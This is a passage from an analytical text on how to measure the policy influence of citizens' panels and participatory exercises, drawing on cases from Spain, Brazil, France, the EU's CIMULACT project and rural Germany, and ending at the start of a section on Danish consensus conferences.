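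Partial adoption matters most in practice, since governments often take some of a panel's proposals and leave the rest. In Flanders, adopting one of the two measures still left ratings 0.15 to 0.32 points lower than having no panel. Van Dijk and Lefevere had not predicted this and call the analysis exploratory. Partial adoption may also look harsher in a story with only two proposals than in a case like Brussels, where the residents had 74 ideas and few people could have said how many ended up in the plan.

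### The cost of asking for acceptance

The Indonesian and Irish results support one of the sceptics' claims, that participation can make a decision more acceptable while changing its content little or not at all. They do not show that officials use participation for this purpose. The villagers in Olken's study had a real choice, and they were not deceived even if they chose what a meeting would have chosen.

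The Flemish result points to a risk that sceptical accounts tend to neglect. If a government sets up a panel purely to win acceptance, and the panel recommends something far from what the government already plans, going ahead anyway could lose it support. If the Irish result is the better guide, it would instead lose most of the acceptance it hoped to gain. The government can reduce this risk by asking only questions whose likely answers suit it, which is one reason why the openness of the question helps to distinguish influence from legitimation. But fear of a backlash could also lead a minister to adopt a proposal she dislikes, which would be influence. None of these experiments tested how national politicians respond to a panel, so they cannot show which reaction is more common.

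The risk also depends on whether people find out. Van Dijk and Lefevere's respondents read about the panel and the government's refusal one after the other, then gave their opinion straight away. Outside the experiment, many months can pass between a panel's report and the decision, and newspapers may cover neither. Ignoring an obscure panel on a new technology probably does a government little harm, just as following its advice would win little support. The harm should be greater if the panel has been widely publicised or a campaign group takes up its cause. A convincing explanation might reduce the harm, but neither survey experiment tested this.

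The field experiments leave a larger gap, because none randomised a national decision about technology. Villagers choosing between a road and a well already know a lot about both and will live beside the result. Members of a panel on an unfamiliar technology depend far more on their briefing material and on whoever leads the discussion, so the leader effects in São Tomé may be a better guide to such panels than the village ballots. A government takes such a decision only once, but an organiser with several dozen recommendations could send a randomly chosen half to the officials drafting a policy, hold back the rest until the draft is finished, and count how many from each half appear in it.

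## Counting which recommendations were adopted

Few organisers randomise anything, so most researchers who want to know what became of a panel's recommendations compare them with later laws, plans or spending and count the matches. Vrydagh calls this the congruency approach. It takes much less work than a full case study, which makes it practical to compare dozens of exercises. However, it measures only uptake, and the percentage of matches depends heavily on choices that readers rarely see.

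### From a list of ideas to a percentage

Even finding the list of proposals can be difficult. Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith (2016), in *Tracing the Impact of Proposals from Participatory Processes*, describe searching the records of exercises that Spanish local councils ran between 2007 and 2011. They had assumed that each exercise would end in a list of proposals, but some had left no list and others had left several, one for each stage. Organisers who merged the lists often did so without answering to the participants. A proposal dropped during the merging isn't counted, so it can't lower the adoption rate.

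Researchers then usually count each proposal as one unit, whatever its size. One Spanish strategic plan included both finishing the reconstruction of a historic castle and creating a walking trail from it. A council that created only the trail would be counted as adopting half of these two proposals. Across the sample, the proposals' known costs ranged from nothing to €17 million.

Researchers must next decide what counts as a match. Vrydagh distinguishes between how a policy frames an issue, its goals and its means, and asks how concrete each is. The Brussels residents, for example, wanted trees in place of parking spaces. The mobility plan mentioned the idea but set no target and provided no means of reaching one, so Vrydagh coded it as partial uptake. The Spanish team was stricter in one respect, because it checked whether councils had acted. If a council formally accepted a proposal and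 then did nothing, the team recorded a failure, whereas a researcher who read only the council's plans would have recorded a success.

Partial adoption covers varied outcomes. In Spain it included an activity that residents proposed for weekdays but the council held only at weekends, and a facility that the council built in a different part of town. It also included 29 proposals that councils carried out for a few years and then abandoned, and 41 that they changed so much that any resemblance to the original was debatable. Advocates can therefore report more successes than sceptics by counting all of these cases.

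The count also depends on when the researcher looks, because an early count will miss slow projects and a late one will include changes that have other causes. In Brussels, the first version of the mobility plan fully matched 32 of the residents' ideas, and the final version, about a year later, fully matched 41. But the people Vrydagh interviewed did not think the panel had influenced the later changes, which came out of negotiations over technical details. The final plan also had a longer section explaining the motives behind it, so there was more text that could match the residents' ideas.

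### What Spanish councils did with 611 proposals

Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) used the Spanish records in *Cherry-picking participation* to study which proposals succeed. Their sample covered 39 exercises in 25 municipalities in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid. Some were participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend a sum the council has set aside. The others were strategic plans, standing advisory councils and one-off consultations. The team took up to 20 proposals from each exercise, choosing at random where there were more, for a total of 611. In 2014, three to seven years after the exercises, they traced the proposals through documents and 162 interviews with officials, politicians from both sides, participants and others.

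The team had reliable information on the outcomes of 555 proposals. Councils had fully implemented 36% of them, had modified or partly implemented about 32%, and had rejected or never carried out another 32%. This adoption rate was higher than earlier research had suggested. Font and colleagues acknowledge that it may be somewhat overstated, because badly run exercises leave fewer records and council staff supplied much of the information. Many of the proposals were also small and uncontroversial.

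To see what distinguished the successes, the team fitted an ordered logistic regression to 540 proposals. This model treats rejection, partial implementation and full implementation as three steps on a scale. For each step *k*, it assumes that

log (probability of a better outcome than *k* ÷ probability of *k* or worse) = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *u* − *c*ₖ

The *x* terms are features of the proposal, the exercise and the municipality, and each *b* measures how much a feature matters when the others stay the same. The term *u* accounts for proposals from the same exercise tending to have similar outcomes, and *c*ₖ marks the boundary between steps. Full support from both the governing politicians and the responsible civil servants had a coefficient of 1.625, which multiplies the odds of a better outcome by *e*¹·⁶²⁵, or about five. Challenging the council's existing practice had a coefficient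 of −0.896, which multiplies the odds by about 0.4.

The table gives the probabilities that the model predicts for the six features with a significant effect.

| Feature | Value | Rejected | Fully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from politicians and civil servants | Both | 20% | 46% |
| | One or neither | 50% | 17% |
| Challenges existing practice | No | 24% | 42% |
| | Yes | 40% | 26% |
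| Cost | Low | 21% | 49% |
| | High | 44% | 24% |
| Outside funding available | Yes | 21% | 49% |
| | No | 36% | 31% |
| Quality of the exercise (facilitators, outside consultants, good information) | All three | 23% | 45% |
| | None | 44% | 24% |
| Type of exercise | Participatory budget | 19% | 51% |
| | Other | 36% | 30% |

The municipality's size, wealth and experience with participation made no significant difference, nor did the ideology of its governing party. The proposal itself mattered more. Councils fully implemented every proposal in only four of the 39 exercises and none in only three, so nearly all of them were choosing from the lists they received.

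Font and colleagues conclude that councils cherry-pick proposals, and that many of the successful ones would probably have gone ahead without any participation. The strong effect of internal support is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because participants may have won over some of the officials who supported their proposals. The interviews also took place after everyone knew which proposals had succeeded, and people may remember liking a finished project more than they did at the time.

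Adoption of unwelcome proposals is the strongest sign of influence, and the results for these are more encouraging for advocates. In the model, expensive proposals have a 24% chance of full implementation and challenging ones 26%. Font and colleagues also cite the 17% chance for proposals without full internal support as evidence that councils sometimes act against their expressed interests. That interpretation seems too generous, since the category includes proposals that either the politicians or the civil servants strongly supported. A proposal that challenged existing practice could also have suited a new mayor who wanted to change it.

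Participatory budgets did best, probably because the council had already committed the money and participants often helped to oversee how it was spent. Exercises on technology policy seldom have either advantage. They look more like strategic planning, which has long horizons and gives officials many chances to alter or drop a proposal.

When the councils rejected or substantially changed a proposal, they usually gave no public explanation. Participants therefore had little chance to learn whether a proposal had failed because it was illegal, it was too expensive or somebody disliked it.

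### Brazilian conferences and national laws

Most Spanish proposals concerned local projects, so they provide little evidence on whether participants can change national legislation. Brazil's national public policy conferences are a better test. They begin with local meetings, which send delegates to state meetings and then to a national one. Ordinary citizens take part alongside officials and civil society organisations. Pogrebinschi and Ryan (2017), in *Moving beyond input legitimacy*, compared 31 conferences held under President Lula between 2003 and 2009, each with between 10,000 and more than 524,000 participants. They looked for bills and laws that matched the final recommendations.

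Pogrebinschi and Ryan used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that searches for combinations of conditions that nearly always accompany an outcome. They scored each conference from 0 to 1 on how far it belonged to a category, such as conferences with mass participation. In nearly every case where recommendations became law, the conference had either attracted very large numbers of people or concentrated its discussions in relatively few local meetings. Recommendations almost always became law when a conference had mass participation, took place in a policy field where conferences were still new, and dealt with redistribution or the recognition of minorities. The first conferences on women, racial equality and youth all met these conditions. But the successful combinations they identified account for only about 37% of the legislative success they measured, which means that much of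 it must have come about in other ways.

The length of the list also affected their results. They measured influence on the legislative agenda by dividing the number of matching bills by the number of recommendations, so a conference could lower its score just by making more recommendations. Conferences on redistribution and recognition averaged 58 recommendations, and the others averaged 32. The first group tended to do worse on this measure, although its recommendations more often became law.

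The best-known match is the Maria da Penha Law of 2006, which made domestic violence a punishable crime. Many recommendations from the 2004 conference on women anticipated it. But the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights had already called on Brazil in 2001 to reform its handling of domestic violence, after examining the case of the woman the law is named after. The conference may have helped pass the law, but we can't tell from the match how much. Pogrebinschi and Ryan acknowledge that they cannot rule out that governments used some conferences only to legitimate decisions made elsewhere. They also suggest that recommendations on social policy may have succeeded because Lula's Workers' Party and its allies favoured such policies anyway.

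### The French climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit the proposals of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter" to a referendum, a parliamentary vote or direct regulation. This was an unusually strong promise, so counting what became of the proposals was bound to cause disagreement. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 randomly selected people developed proposals to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. According to the French Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), which organised the convention, they handed 149 proposals to the government on 21 June 2020. *Deliberating on Climate Action*, an account by researchers who observed the debates, reports that Macron committed himself to 146 of them.

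Counting commitments would therefore give 98%. In *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) found that the authorities later implemented 20% of the recommendations as the citizens wrote them and another 51% in modified form. A supporter can say that 71% had some effect on policy, while a critic can say that four out of five were changed or not carried out.

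In a text published with their proposals, the members of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat defined "without filter" as without rewording or adaptation. By that standard, the modified measures look like broken promises, and 20% is the figure to use. But Macron's promise concerned how the proposals would reach parliament or the voters, either of which could still have rejected them. The members acknowledged this when they wrote that success would also depend on the legislature. To measure how far Macron kept his word, a researcher would have to compare the citizens' text with what the government submitted, leaving aside what parliament did later.

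Verdicts on the convention also differed over time. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, presented it as a warning about promises that a state cannot keep. Campaigners were disappointed too, and Extinction Rebellion UK, in *La Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, asked whether it had been much ado about not a lot. About four years after Courant, Averchenkova and colleagues judged that the convention had influenced policy more than people generally assumed. Some of the difference may be due to measures that took years to arrive. The rest is probably because Courant was judging the state against its promise.

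Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government favoured incentives over regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations. A simple tally counts a subsidy and a ban equally, but if the rejected regulations would have cut emissions more than the adopted incentives, the adopted proposals would achieve much less than 71% of the convention's intended effect on the climate.

There is some evidence that the citizens added to the debate. According to Averchenkova and colleagues, several of their recommendations had not been part of established political discussion before the convention. *The Citizens' Convention on Climate*, a commentary from the French policy research institute IDDRI, says the citizens based some food and farming measures on a recent national food conference and on debates about reforming the EU's agricultural policy. The new recommendations are a better place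 to look for influence, and counting them separately from those with a longer history would be more useful than either headline figure.

### When the European Commission replies to citizens

European Union institutions often report on their own response to the advice they receive. The Conference on the Future of Europe ran from 2021 to 2022 and included four panels of about 200 randomly selected citizens each. It ended with 49 proposals, which contained more than 300 measures. The adoption rate can be calculated over proposals or over measures, and the results can be very different, because a proposal with eight measures may count as adopted if the Commission acts on one of them.

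The Commission's reply of June 2022 sorted its responses into four groups: existing policies, laws it had already proposed that Parliament and the member states still had to pass, plans it said it would develop with the citizens' ideas in mind, and new initiatives. All four can support a claim that the EU is doing what citizens asked, but only the last two could contain policies that the conference changed. To identify those policies, somebody would have to check what officials intended before the conference began.

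The conference's membership also complicates the count, because politicians could influence the proposals before they received them. The plenary that drew up the final proposals included citizens and members of national parliaments, the European Parliament, governments and the Commission. High uptake might therefore mean that politicians listened to the citizens, or that they had already negotiated the proposals into a form they could accept.

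The Commission then organised panels on individual subjects, including one on virtual worlds, the immersive online environments often called metaverses. About 150 randomly selected people met between February and April 2023 and made 23 recommendations. The Commission published its strategy in July, less than three months later. This is close to an ideal case for researchers in one respect, because one panel on one technology fed into one document. But the short interval suggests that officials had done much of the work before the panel finished.

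Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the internal market, had already set out priorities for the metaverse in September 2022, under the headings of people, technologies and infrastructure. They included support for Europe's virtual-reality industry, so where the strategy promised similar support, a match with the panel's recommendations is weak evidence of influence. The clearest link is the Commission's commitment to promote the guiding principles for virtual worlds that the panel had produced, and to prepare guidance materials for the public. However, promoting the principles places no duty on companies that run virtual worlds. In Vrydagh's terms, it is closer to framing than to a concrete means.

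The strategy consisted largely of plans for funding, guidance and cooperation and was not a law, so its publication did little to determine what would happen. One of its flagship projects moved ahead in February 2024, when the Commission set up a consortium of member states to connect digital models of cities. But cities had been building such models before the panel met, so this project is also weak evidence of the panel's influence. To credit the panel with anything the Commission has done by 2026, a researcher would need to show that the action carries out one of the 23 recommendations and was missing from the 2022 plans.

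### An invented panel on delivery drones

An invented example shows how much such checks can lower a reported adoption rate. Suppose a transport ministry asks a citizens' panel how to regulate delivery drones. The panel makes 40 recommendations, and 22 appear in the final policy. The ministry announces that it has adopted 55% of the public's advice.

A researcher obtains the draft that officials had written before the panel first met and finds 14 of the 22 measures in it. Of the remaining eight, three were also long-standing demands of a well-organised pilots' union. The researcher traces the other five through dated drafts and interviews with the officials who wrote them. For three of these five, the drafts and interviews both indicate that an official added the measure because of the panel's report.

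| Recommendations counted | Number | Share of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Appear in the final policy | 22 | 55% |
| Were not already in the draft | 8 | 20% |
| Had no organised lobby behind them | 5 | 12.5% |
| Have a documented link to the panel | 3 | 7.5% |

The first figure is a correct measure of uptake, and the last is a cautious estimate of influence. The steps between them are less certain than they look. The union may have asked for its three measures for ten years without success and got them only because the panel agreed, in which case removing them undercounts the panel's influence. The two measures without a documented link might also have come from the panel, through an unrecorded conversation. If the draft is a fair record of what the ministry would have done, the panel added between three and eight measures, or 7.5% to 20% of what it proposed.

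The Brussels count shrank in a similar way, but few published counts go beyond the first step. Vrydagh recommends interviewing at least one person from each institution that handled the advice.

### Influence that leaves no match

The same methods can miss influence. Suppose the drone ministry announced its panel a year in advance. Officials who expected the panel to demand limits on noise might have written those limits into the draft to avoid an embarrassing argument. The researcher would then find the limits in the early draft and subtract them, although they would not have been there without the panel. A document from before anyone knew that a panel would take place is a safer baseline, but it helps only if officials wrote down what they wanted.

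A panel can also lead officials to drop a plan. The ministry might abandon a proposal for night flights, for example, because it expects the members to object. Neither the recommendations nor the final policy would then mention night flights, so a researcher comparing the two would miss the panel's influence. Vrydagh calls this an inhibiting influence and found no example of it in the Brussels documents or interviews. It would be easy to overlook, because officials have little reason to publicize a plan they have dropped.

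Some effects appear outside the policy the researcher is reading. The Brussels panel was the regional parliament's first experience of citizen participation. Several members and officials liked it enough to go further, and two years later the parliament changed its rules to create committees in which randomly selected citizens deliberate with elected members. This lasting change in how the region makes policy doesn't raise the score of any of the 74 ideas about transport. A count also leaves out conceptual influence.

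The choice of documents can also hide ordinary successes. At Brazil's 2007 conference on cities, the organisers separated recommendations that needed legislation from those that ministries could carry out themselves, and sent each kind to the appropriate branch of government. Pogrebinschi and Ryan counted bills and laws, so their results left out anything a ministry did without a new law.

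## Citizens' visions compared with expert advice on research funding

A body that plans research funding may have no early draft showing what it would have done without the public. But it usually has expert foresight reports, many of them published, which give a rough idea of the agenda officials would set if they listened only to experts. If citizens ask for the same research as the experts, an exercise adds no new content, though it may help an item survive a round of cuts. If they ask for something different, they could change the agenda, but the difference alone doesn't show that they did, because officials can ignore new ideas as easily as familiar ones.

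### How a vision becomes a research topic

The method behind CIMULACT, the EU-wide visioning project that ended in 23 proposed research topics, came from CIVISTI, a smaller project that ran in seven European countries from 2008 to 2011. The Danish Board of Technology, which organised both, planned CIVISTI in four steps. First, panels of citizens described the futures they hoped for and their concerns. The organisers then drew up criteria for turning these visions into areas of research, and experts and stakeholders used the criteria to write recommendations. Finally, the citizens met again to check, supplement and rank the recommendations, which gave them a chance to mark down any that were based on a misreading of their visions.

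CIMULACT had more stages and far more people, as Hebáková and colleagues describe.

| Stage | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National workshops, November 2015 to January 2016 | 1,088 citizens | 179 visions |
| Workshop in Paris, February 2016 | 26 project partners and 11 outside experts | 26 "social needs", merged into 12 groups |
| Workshop in Milan, April 2016 | About 100 citizens, experts and project partners | 48 outlines of research programmes |
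| National workshops and online consultation, August to October 2016 | 977 people in the workshops, 3,458 online | Comments and ratings |
| Conference in Brussels, December 2016 | 46 project partners, 11 experts, 2 advisers and 16 Commission officials | 23 research topics |

An idea could be dropped at any of these stages. In the first, the national workshops, each participant wrote one or two short descriptions of a desirable future. Each table selected or combined these into two shared futures, everyone in the room voted on them with stickers, and the table developed one of the two into a vision. The discussion probably improved many of the ideas, but an unusual idea could survive only if the rest of the table came to support it.

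Security became less prominent between the citizens' visions and the final topics. Hebáková and colleagues report that at least 9% of the 179 visions touched on each of the seven "societal challenges" in the EU's research programme, including the one on protecting Europe's freedom and security. None of the 23 final topics dealt explicitly with that challenge. Citizens may have cared more about health and community life, which came up much more often. But project partners and outside experts merged the visions into needs in Paris, so the citizens could not object at that point if they thought something important was missing.

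Experts may also bring their own preferences to the recommendations they draft. Repo and Matschoss, who studied a similar process, concluded that experts had favoured technical visions over social and personal ones. CIMULACT's organisers tried to prevent this by bringing some of the citizens to Milan and consulting the public again in the autumn. But they dropped CIVISTI's last step, in which citizens had the final say on the ranking. Instead, a conference of organisers, experts and officials chose the final 23 topics.

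CIMULACT's format also let citizens say what research should be for, but gave them little room to say that a line of research should stop. The organisers asked for desirable futures, and participants who were afraid of something could describe a future in which people had overcome it. The Commission officials whom Hebáková and colleagues interviewed liked this. In their experience, citizens consulted about research had mostly talked about their fears of technology, and CIMULACT turned those fears into expectations that a research programme could try to meet.

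### Sixteen expert reports and 46 topics

In *But do they deliver?* (2018), Rosa, Gudowsky and Warnke tested whether CIMULACT had produced anything that experts had not. They collected 16 expert foresight reports that were also meant to inform EU research funding and covered a similarly broad range of subjects. They compared these with 46 CIMULACT topics, the 23 final ones and the 23 that the Brussels conference had passed over.

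Two readers searched the reports for passages that matched the key ideas of each topic. This gave the first measure, coverage, which is the number of reports with at least one matching passage. Two assessors then scored how closely each report agreed with the topic:

- 0 if the report had no matching passage
- 1 if it discussed part of the topic but differed on goals, expected impact or perspective
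- 2 if it generally matched but missed key components
- 3 if it matched very closely

Where the assessors differed by more than one point, they went back to the texts and discussed them until they were closer, and then took the average. The second measure, alignment, is the total of these scores as a share of the maximum. The third multiplies the first two:

combined score = (reports covering the topic ÷ 16) × (alignment points ÷ 48)

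The topic "Data for all", for example, called for sharing the power of data more widely. Thirteen of the 16 reports covered it, and they earned 27 of the 48 possible points. Multiplying these two fractions gives a combined score of 45.7%, the highest of any topic. Citizens and experts both wanted research on keeping personal data secure and on better methods of analysis. But the CIMULACT topic also included open access to data, training so that people could use data in their own communities, and ways to use it in collective decisions. The experts often assumed that companies would own the data and the analysis.

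Rosa and colleagues discuss five topics in detail. The last column of the table, recalculated from their published scores, gives each topic's average score, on a scale from 0 to 3, among only the reports that covered it.

| Topic | Reports covering it | Alignment | Combined score | Average where covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology as a means of well-being | 9 of 16 | 0.271 | 15.2% | 1.4 |
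| Good food research | 11 of 16 | 0.354 | 24.3% | 1.5 |
| Evidence-based personalised healthcare | 12 of 16 | 0.448 | 33.6% | 1.8 |
| More sustainable and liveable cities | 12 of 16 | 0.500 | 37.5% | 2.0 |
| Data for all | 13 of 16 | 0.563 | 45.7% | 2.1 |

All 46 topics scored below 50%, and only 12 scored above 25%. Rosa and colleagues conclude that nearly three-quarters of the topics differed significantly from the experts' proposals, and that this makes a strong case for more such exercises.

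The reported differences are believable and mostly about values. On health, both experts and citizens expected wearable monitors and services based on personal data. The CIMULACT topic also included recommendations that doctors learn social psychology, that patients learn about health and lifestyle, and that both gain the digital skills they would need. On technology and well-being, experts wrote about regional and global effects, while the CIMULACT topic covered screen addiction, exploitation at work and people's control over their own devices. On cities, many experts looked to sensors and data analysis, while the citizens' topic included a call for research done together with residents. This fits the theory that lay people contribute more to judgments about what matters than to technical knowledge.

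The percentages are much less convincing. A report that omits a topic lowers the topic's coverage and also scores zero for alignment, so the combined score penalises the omission twice. Rosa and colleagues call 25% a seemingly low threshold, which a topic would reach if half the reports covered it and roughly half agreed with it. By their own scoring, such a topic would get only 12.5%. If half the reports covered a topic, all eight would have to agree with it almost perfectly for it to reach 25%. They also treat the much lower scores for alignment than for coverage as a sign of novelty, but alignment can never be higher than coverage when reports that omit a topic count as zero. The recalculated averages suggest a milder conclusion, that experts who discussed data or cities generally agreed with the citizens' topics but left out important parts, while those who discussed well-being approached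 it quite differently.

The comparison also lacks a baseline for how much the expert reports differ from one another. Experts disagree, and a topic taken from one of the 16 reports might score below 50% against the other 15. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from asking citizens and how much would appear between any two documents on the future. Some mismatch was likely whoever wrote the CIMULACT topics, because each was a one-page proposal with a stated challenge, scope and expected impact, whereas the reports often discussed general trends.

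The choice of reports probably also made the citizens look more original. Rosa and colleagues left out reports on a single sector, even though these were very detailed, because they wanted documents as broad as CIMULACT. But a proposal to train doctors in social psychology is more likely to appear in a report on healthcare than in a survey of all European research. Officials who plan health research may have been quite familiar with the topic even if none of the 16 reports covered it.

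The topics were also not purely the work of citizens, because experts and Commission officials had helped to draft, merge and edit them before Rosa and colleagues made their comparison. The food topic, for example, asks for research on the effects of biotechnology "in a comprehensive and systemic way", which does not sound much like citizens discussing food. Crediting citizens with a particular demand would require finding it in their original visions.

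### From topics to calls for research

Some of the topics did differ from expert advice, so CIMULACT could in principle have shifted the EU's agenda. The eight topics that did not overlap with the Horizon 2020 work programme for 2018 to 2020 are more revealing than the 15 that did. Hebáková and colleagues found no match for "Balanced work-life model", "Debating alternative economic models" or "Technology as a means of well-being". The last of these had the lowest combined score of the five topics in the table above. The organisers' own *Outlooks of Citizens-Based Future-Oriented Agenda Setting* (2018) names well-being and work-life balance as desires that expert foresight systematically ignored, and the work programme also apparently gave them little space.

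Matching the two sets of results by title roughly supports the same conclusion. In the comparison with expert reports, 12 of the 15 topics that overlapped with the programme had combined scores of at least 15%, as did four of the eight that did not overlap. Some titles changed between the two lists and the numbers are small, so the difference may be due to chance. But one would expect this pattern if the programme mostly contained what experts had already recommended.

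Hebáková and colleagues also asked three independent experts to examine four of the closer matches. The experts put the overlap at 91% for liveable cities, 81% for a topic on people and technological change, 58% for transport and 48% for personalised medicine. The high overlap on cities is weak evidence of influence, because 12 of the 16 expert reports had also covered that subject and broadly agreed with the citizens. On medicine, the citizens had wanted personalised treatment as part of a holistic approach to health, but the programme took a more scientific and technical approach. On transport, the programme dealt with common European priorities, while the citizens were more interested in local travel and in connecting towns with the countryside.

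Officials' reports give some evidence of real influence, on a small scale. The Commission's research department sent a questionnaire to 215 policy officers. Only 23 completed it, of whom seven had followed CIMULACT closely and three had used its results. Officials who had used the results had more reason to reply, so the share among all 215 was probably lower than three in 23. Two of the three said that citizens' topics had led to a specific call for research proposals or to part of one. One officer explained that a topic in the programme was "the result of three research topics identified by CIMULACT", merged to make it broad enough.

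That statement is the best evidence that the citizens' work changed the text of the programme, because the officer who made it wrote part of the programme and describes how the change happened. The evidence would be stronger if the officer had named the topic, because somebody could then compare the text with an earlier draft. Another officer, who may have been working on the same programme in the same months, did not use the results because the ideas were already in the draft. That officer took the overlap as confirmation that the programme matched citizens' wishes, which is closer to legitimation than to influence.

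Hebáková and colleagues also interviewed five officers and concluded that the interviews "proved" that CIMULACT had affected the programme. "Proved" is too strong, because three of the five had attended the project's conference in Brussels and four had already used its results in some way. They were hardly typical of officials, most of whom had not followed the project. One of the five thought the topics were good enough to justify the programme but would have needed more detail to make a clear statement.

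The European Commission credited CIMULACT more specifically in one part of its work programme, *Smart, green and integrated transport*, than in the general introduction. That part states that citizens' visions had "informed" a number of topics, particularly in the section "Accounting for the people". But the Commission did not list the topics or say what the visions had changed in them, and since it had also paid for CIMULACT, it had a reason to show that the money was well spent.

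The project's lateness only partly explains its limited influence. The final topics reached the Commission about ten months before it published the programme, when officials had already drafted many of the calls. The officers interviewed said that such projects should deliver their results more than a year ahead. However, the 179 visions had been available since early 2016. The programme's parts for 2019 and 2020 were also still provisional when the Commission published it in October 2017, according to the European Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020* (2017), so officials could still have added research on work-life balance. Many were unaware of the project, and most of the respondents who had not followed it said they had known little about its results.

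A citizens' topic that became a call did not necessarily lead to the research citizens wanted, because researchers compete for a call's money and the winners decide much of what they will study. To measure how much money went to research citizens had asked for, an evaluator would have to identify each call that a citizens' topic had shaped, look up its budget, and check whether the winning projects did what the citizens had asked for. Hebáková and colleagues traced the topics only as far as the published programme. Citizens' requests may have directed only a very small fraction of its €30 billion.

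The evidence on Horizon Europe, the larger programme that followed in 2021, consists of officials' expectations. In 2018, they told Hebáková and colleagues that the results were still relevant to preparing the programme and could influence its priorities. An evaluator would now have to establish whether anyone used the results.

### What the participants expected

The citizens who wrote the visions also had some doubts about them. At the end of the national workshops, 964 of the 1,088 participants filled in a questionnaire. About 93% said they would take part in a similar event again, and almost 99% thought the EU should hold more of them. About 80% agreed that their visions would "inspire the future", but only 30% agreed strongly, compared with 40% to 75% for each of the other statements.

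This is mild doubt rather than disillusionment, and the wording makes it hard to interpret. Someone could think that a vision would inspire their own life but change nothing in Brussels, or the reverse. The participants also answered at the end of a long, friendly day, before any official had responded to what they had written. Their satisfaction is good evidence that the workshops were well run, but it doesn't show whether the visions influenced the research programme. It may also have raised expectations that the later stages could not meet.

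### A smaller exercise in rural Germany

CIMULACT's citizens were trying to influence a programme for a whole continent. The German project "Broadening horizons – changing perspectives" worked on a smaller scale, and its experience suggests that distance from the decision matters. It aimed to bring the needs of rural areas into research planning, since most researchers live and work in cities. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded the project from 2017 to 2020, and a centre at the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large applied research organisation, coordinated it.

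The organisers began with 23 people already active in rural life, such as a young farmer, a local journalist and the founder of a shared workspace. These participants used cardboard, cork and cord to build models of the countryside they wanted in 2035. The research team condensed the models into three scenarios, and designers turned parts of these into objects from an imagined future, including milk bottles that a local supply system could track. About 25 people in each of three regions then spent two days discussing the objects and what their own region needed.

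The milk bottles led people in Hesse to notice that their region had plenty of local products but no good shared way of distributing them. On a peninsula in Schleswig-Holstein, the bottles led people to ask why all the hotels and guest houses sent their washing to nearby towns, and to propose that the peninsula have its own laundry.

A mayor and a few hotel owners could act on the laundry idea without any help from Berlin, but it had to become more general to reach national research policy. The researchers sorted the needs from all three regions into six "fields of action", one of which was "Creating value regionally". That heading is broad enough for a ministry to adopt, but readers can't tell from it that one of the original needs was a complaint about hotel sheets. If a later funding programme supported regional value creation, it would match the workshops' results, but also what almost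 any adviser on rural policy might have said. Making an idea more general makes it easier to adopt but harder to trace. CIMULACT had the same difficulty on a larger scale.

The German organisers paid more attention than most to how the results would spread. They invited mayors and regional officials to the workshops and counted on them to pass the results on. Some of them raised the issues in a state parliament or in early discussions about national research agendas, and the Fraunhofer researchers used their own contacts in the federal government. The ideas reached people who could use them, but this does not show that a ministry funded anything differently. The local officials may also have welcomed the workshops as support for things they already wanted.

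### Organisers who evaluate their own work

Nearly all the detailed evidence on these projects comes from people who worked on them. Rosa and colleagues led parts of CIMULACT and acknowledge that this may have affected their judgement. Hebáková and colleagues worked for one of the project's partners. CIMULACT's organisers wrote and analysed the questionnaire for participants, with some help from outside evaluators. In Germany, the researchers who ran the workshops also promoted the results and described their effects.

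There are good reasons for this arrangement. Insiders know where the documents are, and a project officer at the Commission could get a questionnaire to 215 colleagues who might have ignored a stranger. The insiders also didn't hide disappointing results. Hebáková and colleagues, for example, reported how few officials had used the topics. The bias is easier to see in how organisers summarised the evidence. The Danish Board of Technology's *Towards citizen-based research agendas* treated a mention in the Commission's introduction as a sign that the EU had integrated the citizens' visions into its programme, but a few paragraphs later called the extent of this "still unclear".

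The organisers also had an interest in two findings that are in tension. They needed to show that citizens want something different from experts, to justify consulting them, but they also needed the EU's programme to resemble what the citizens wanted, to show that the project had succeeded. CIMULACT's policy brief says that the citizens' agenda contrasts significantly with expert reports, and also that the project confirmed that EU research agendas reflect citizens' essential interests and needs. Both can be true if citizens and officials agree on broad subjects, such as health, and differ on what research should achieve within them. In that case, the EU's programme overlaps with the least new part of the citizens' advice.

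The Brussels conference rejected 23 of the 46 topics, including the two that agreed best with the expert reports, and the comparison with the work programme covered only the 23 it kept. An outside evaluator could use existing material to check the rejected topics against the same programme and roughly estimate how many citizens' wishes would have appeared in it anyway. If the rejected topics appeared about as often as the chosen ones, most of the 65% overlap would be coincidence or shared opinion. If they appeared much less often, the evaluator would still need to find out whether officials had adopted the chosen topics because of the project or had helped to choose topics they already planned to fund.

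## Case studies of national debates on new technologies

National debates about whether to permit or promote a technology are easier to study than citizens' visions for research because they usually end in a publicly recorded decision. Even so, some well-known accounts of public influence are much less convincing when checked against the parliamentary record.

### Denmark and the conference of 1987

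The consensus conference began in 1977, when the US National Institutes of Health started holding meetings of medical experts to settle a dispute over breast cancer screening. Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, recounts that the Danes borrowed the format, replaced the experts with lay people and widened the subject from medicine to technology in society.

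In the Danish version, a steering committee oversees the panel, which prepares over two weekends before the public conference. According to *The Danish consensus conference*, a critical evaluation of the format, the panel is supposed to reach agreement through discussion, without voting or bargaining. On the second day of the conference, the panel cross-examines all the experts together. In *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, Richard Sclove values this step because it lets lay people play the experts off against one another.

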